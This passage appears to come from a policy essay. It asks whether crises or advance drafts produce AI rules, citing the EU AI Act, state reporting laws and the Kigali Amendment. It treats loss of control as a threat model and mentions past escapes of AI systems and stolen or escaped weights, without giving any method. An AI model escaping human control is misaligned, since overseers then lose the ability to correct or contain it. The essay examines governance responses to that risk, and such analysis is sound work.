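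Wilkinson and colleagues could reply that their claim is about global rules, while these are national or regional. That is a fair defence, although the EU's law covers 27 countries and applies to foreign developers that sell there. They could also argue that rules made in calm conditions tend to be weak. The AI Act lost some of its demands on the largest models after lobbying by France and Germany, and New York dropped its earlier trigger for reports of stolen or escaped weights. But crises do not guarantee strong rules either, since the accord that American companies signed in September, after a summer of escapes, is voluntary.

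One of their examples also counts against a strict version of the argument. To show the value of a draft prepared in advance, they cite the Kigali Amendment of 2016, in which countries agreed to phase down a group of powerful greenhouse gases. The text had been ready for years but lacked political agreement, which came without any sudden disaster.

A weaker claim is easier to defend, that a crisis speeds up cooperation and governments can achieve more in one if they have already drafted measures. On that view, existing laws are part of the preparation, because legislators can amend a law faster than they can write a new one. After the July break-in, OpenAI asked California to strengthen its reporting law. Company executives have also been preparing, by working out which policies to offer politicians after a disaster, and a government that has not drafted anything will be choosing among the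 companies' proposals.

Relying on a crisis to prompt action is also riskier for loss of control than for banking or hospital software. The financial crisis and WannaCry were recoverable, so governments could learn from them and write rules for the next time. If people could not regain control of an AI system, there would be no later negotiation at which to use the drafts. An escape that people could still contain might prompt governments to act, but nobody can ensure that the first serious one will be containable. The notification text is short enough for governments to adopt now, while developers have stopped every escape that governments have had to deal with.
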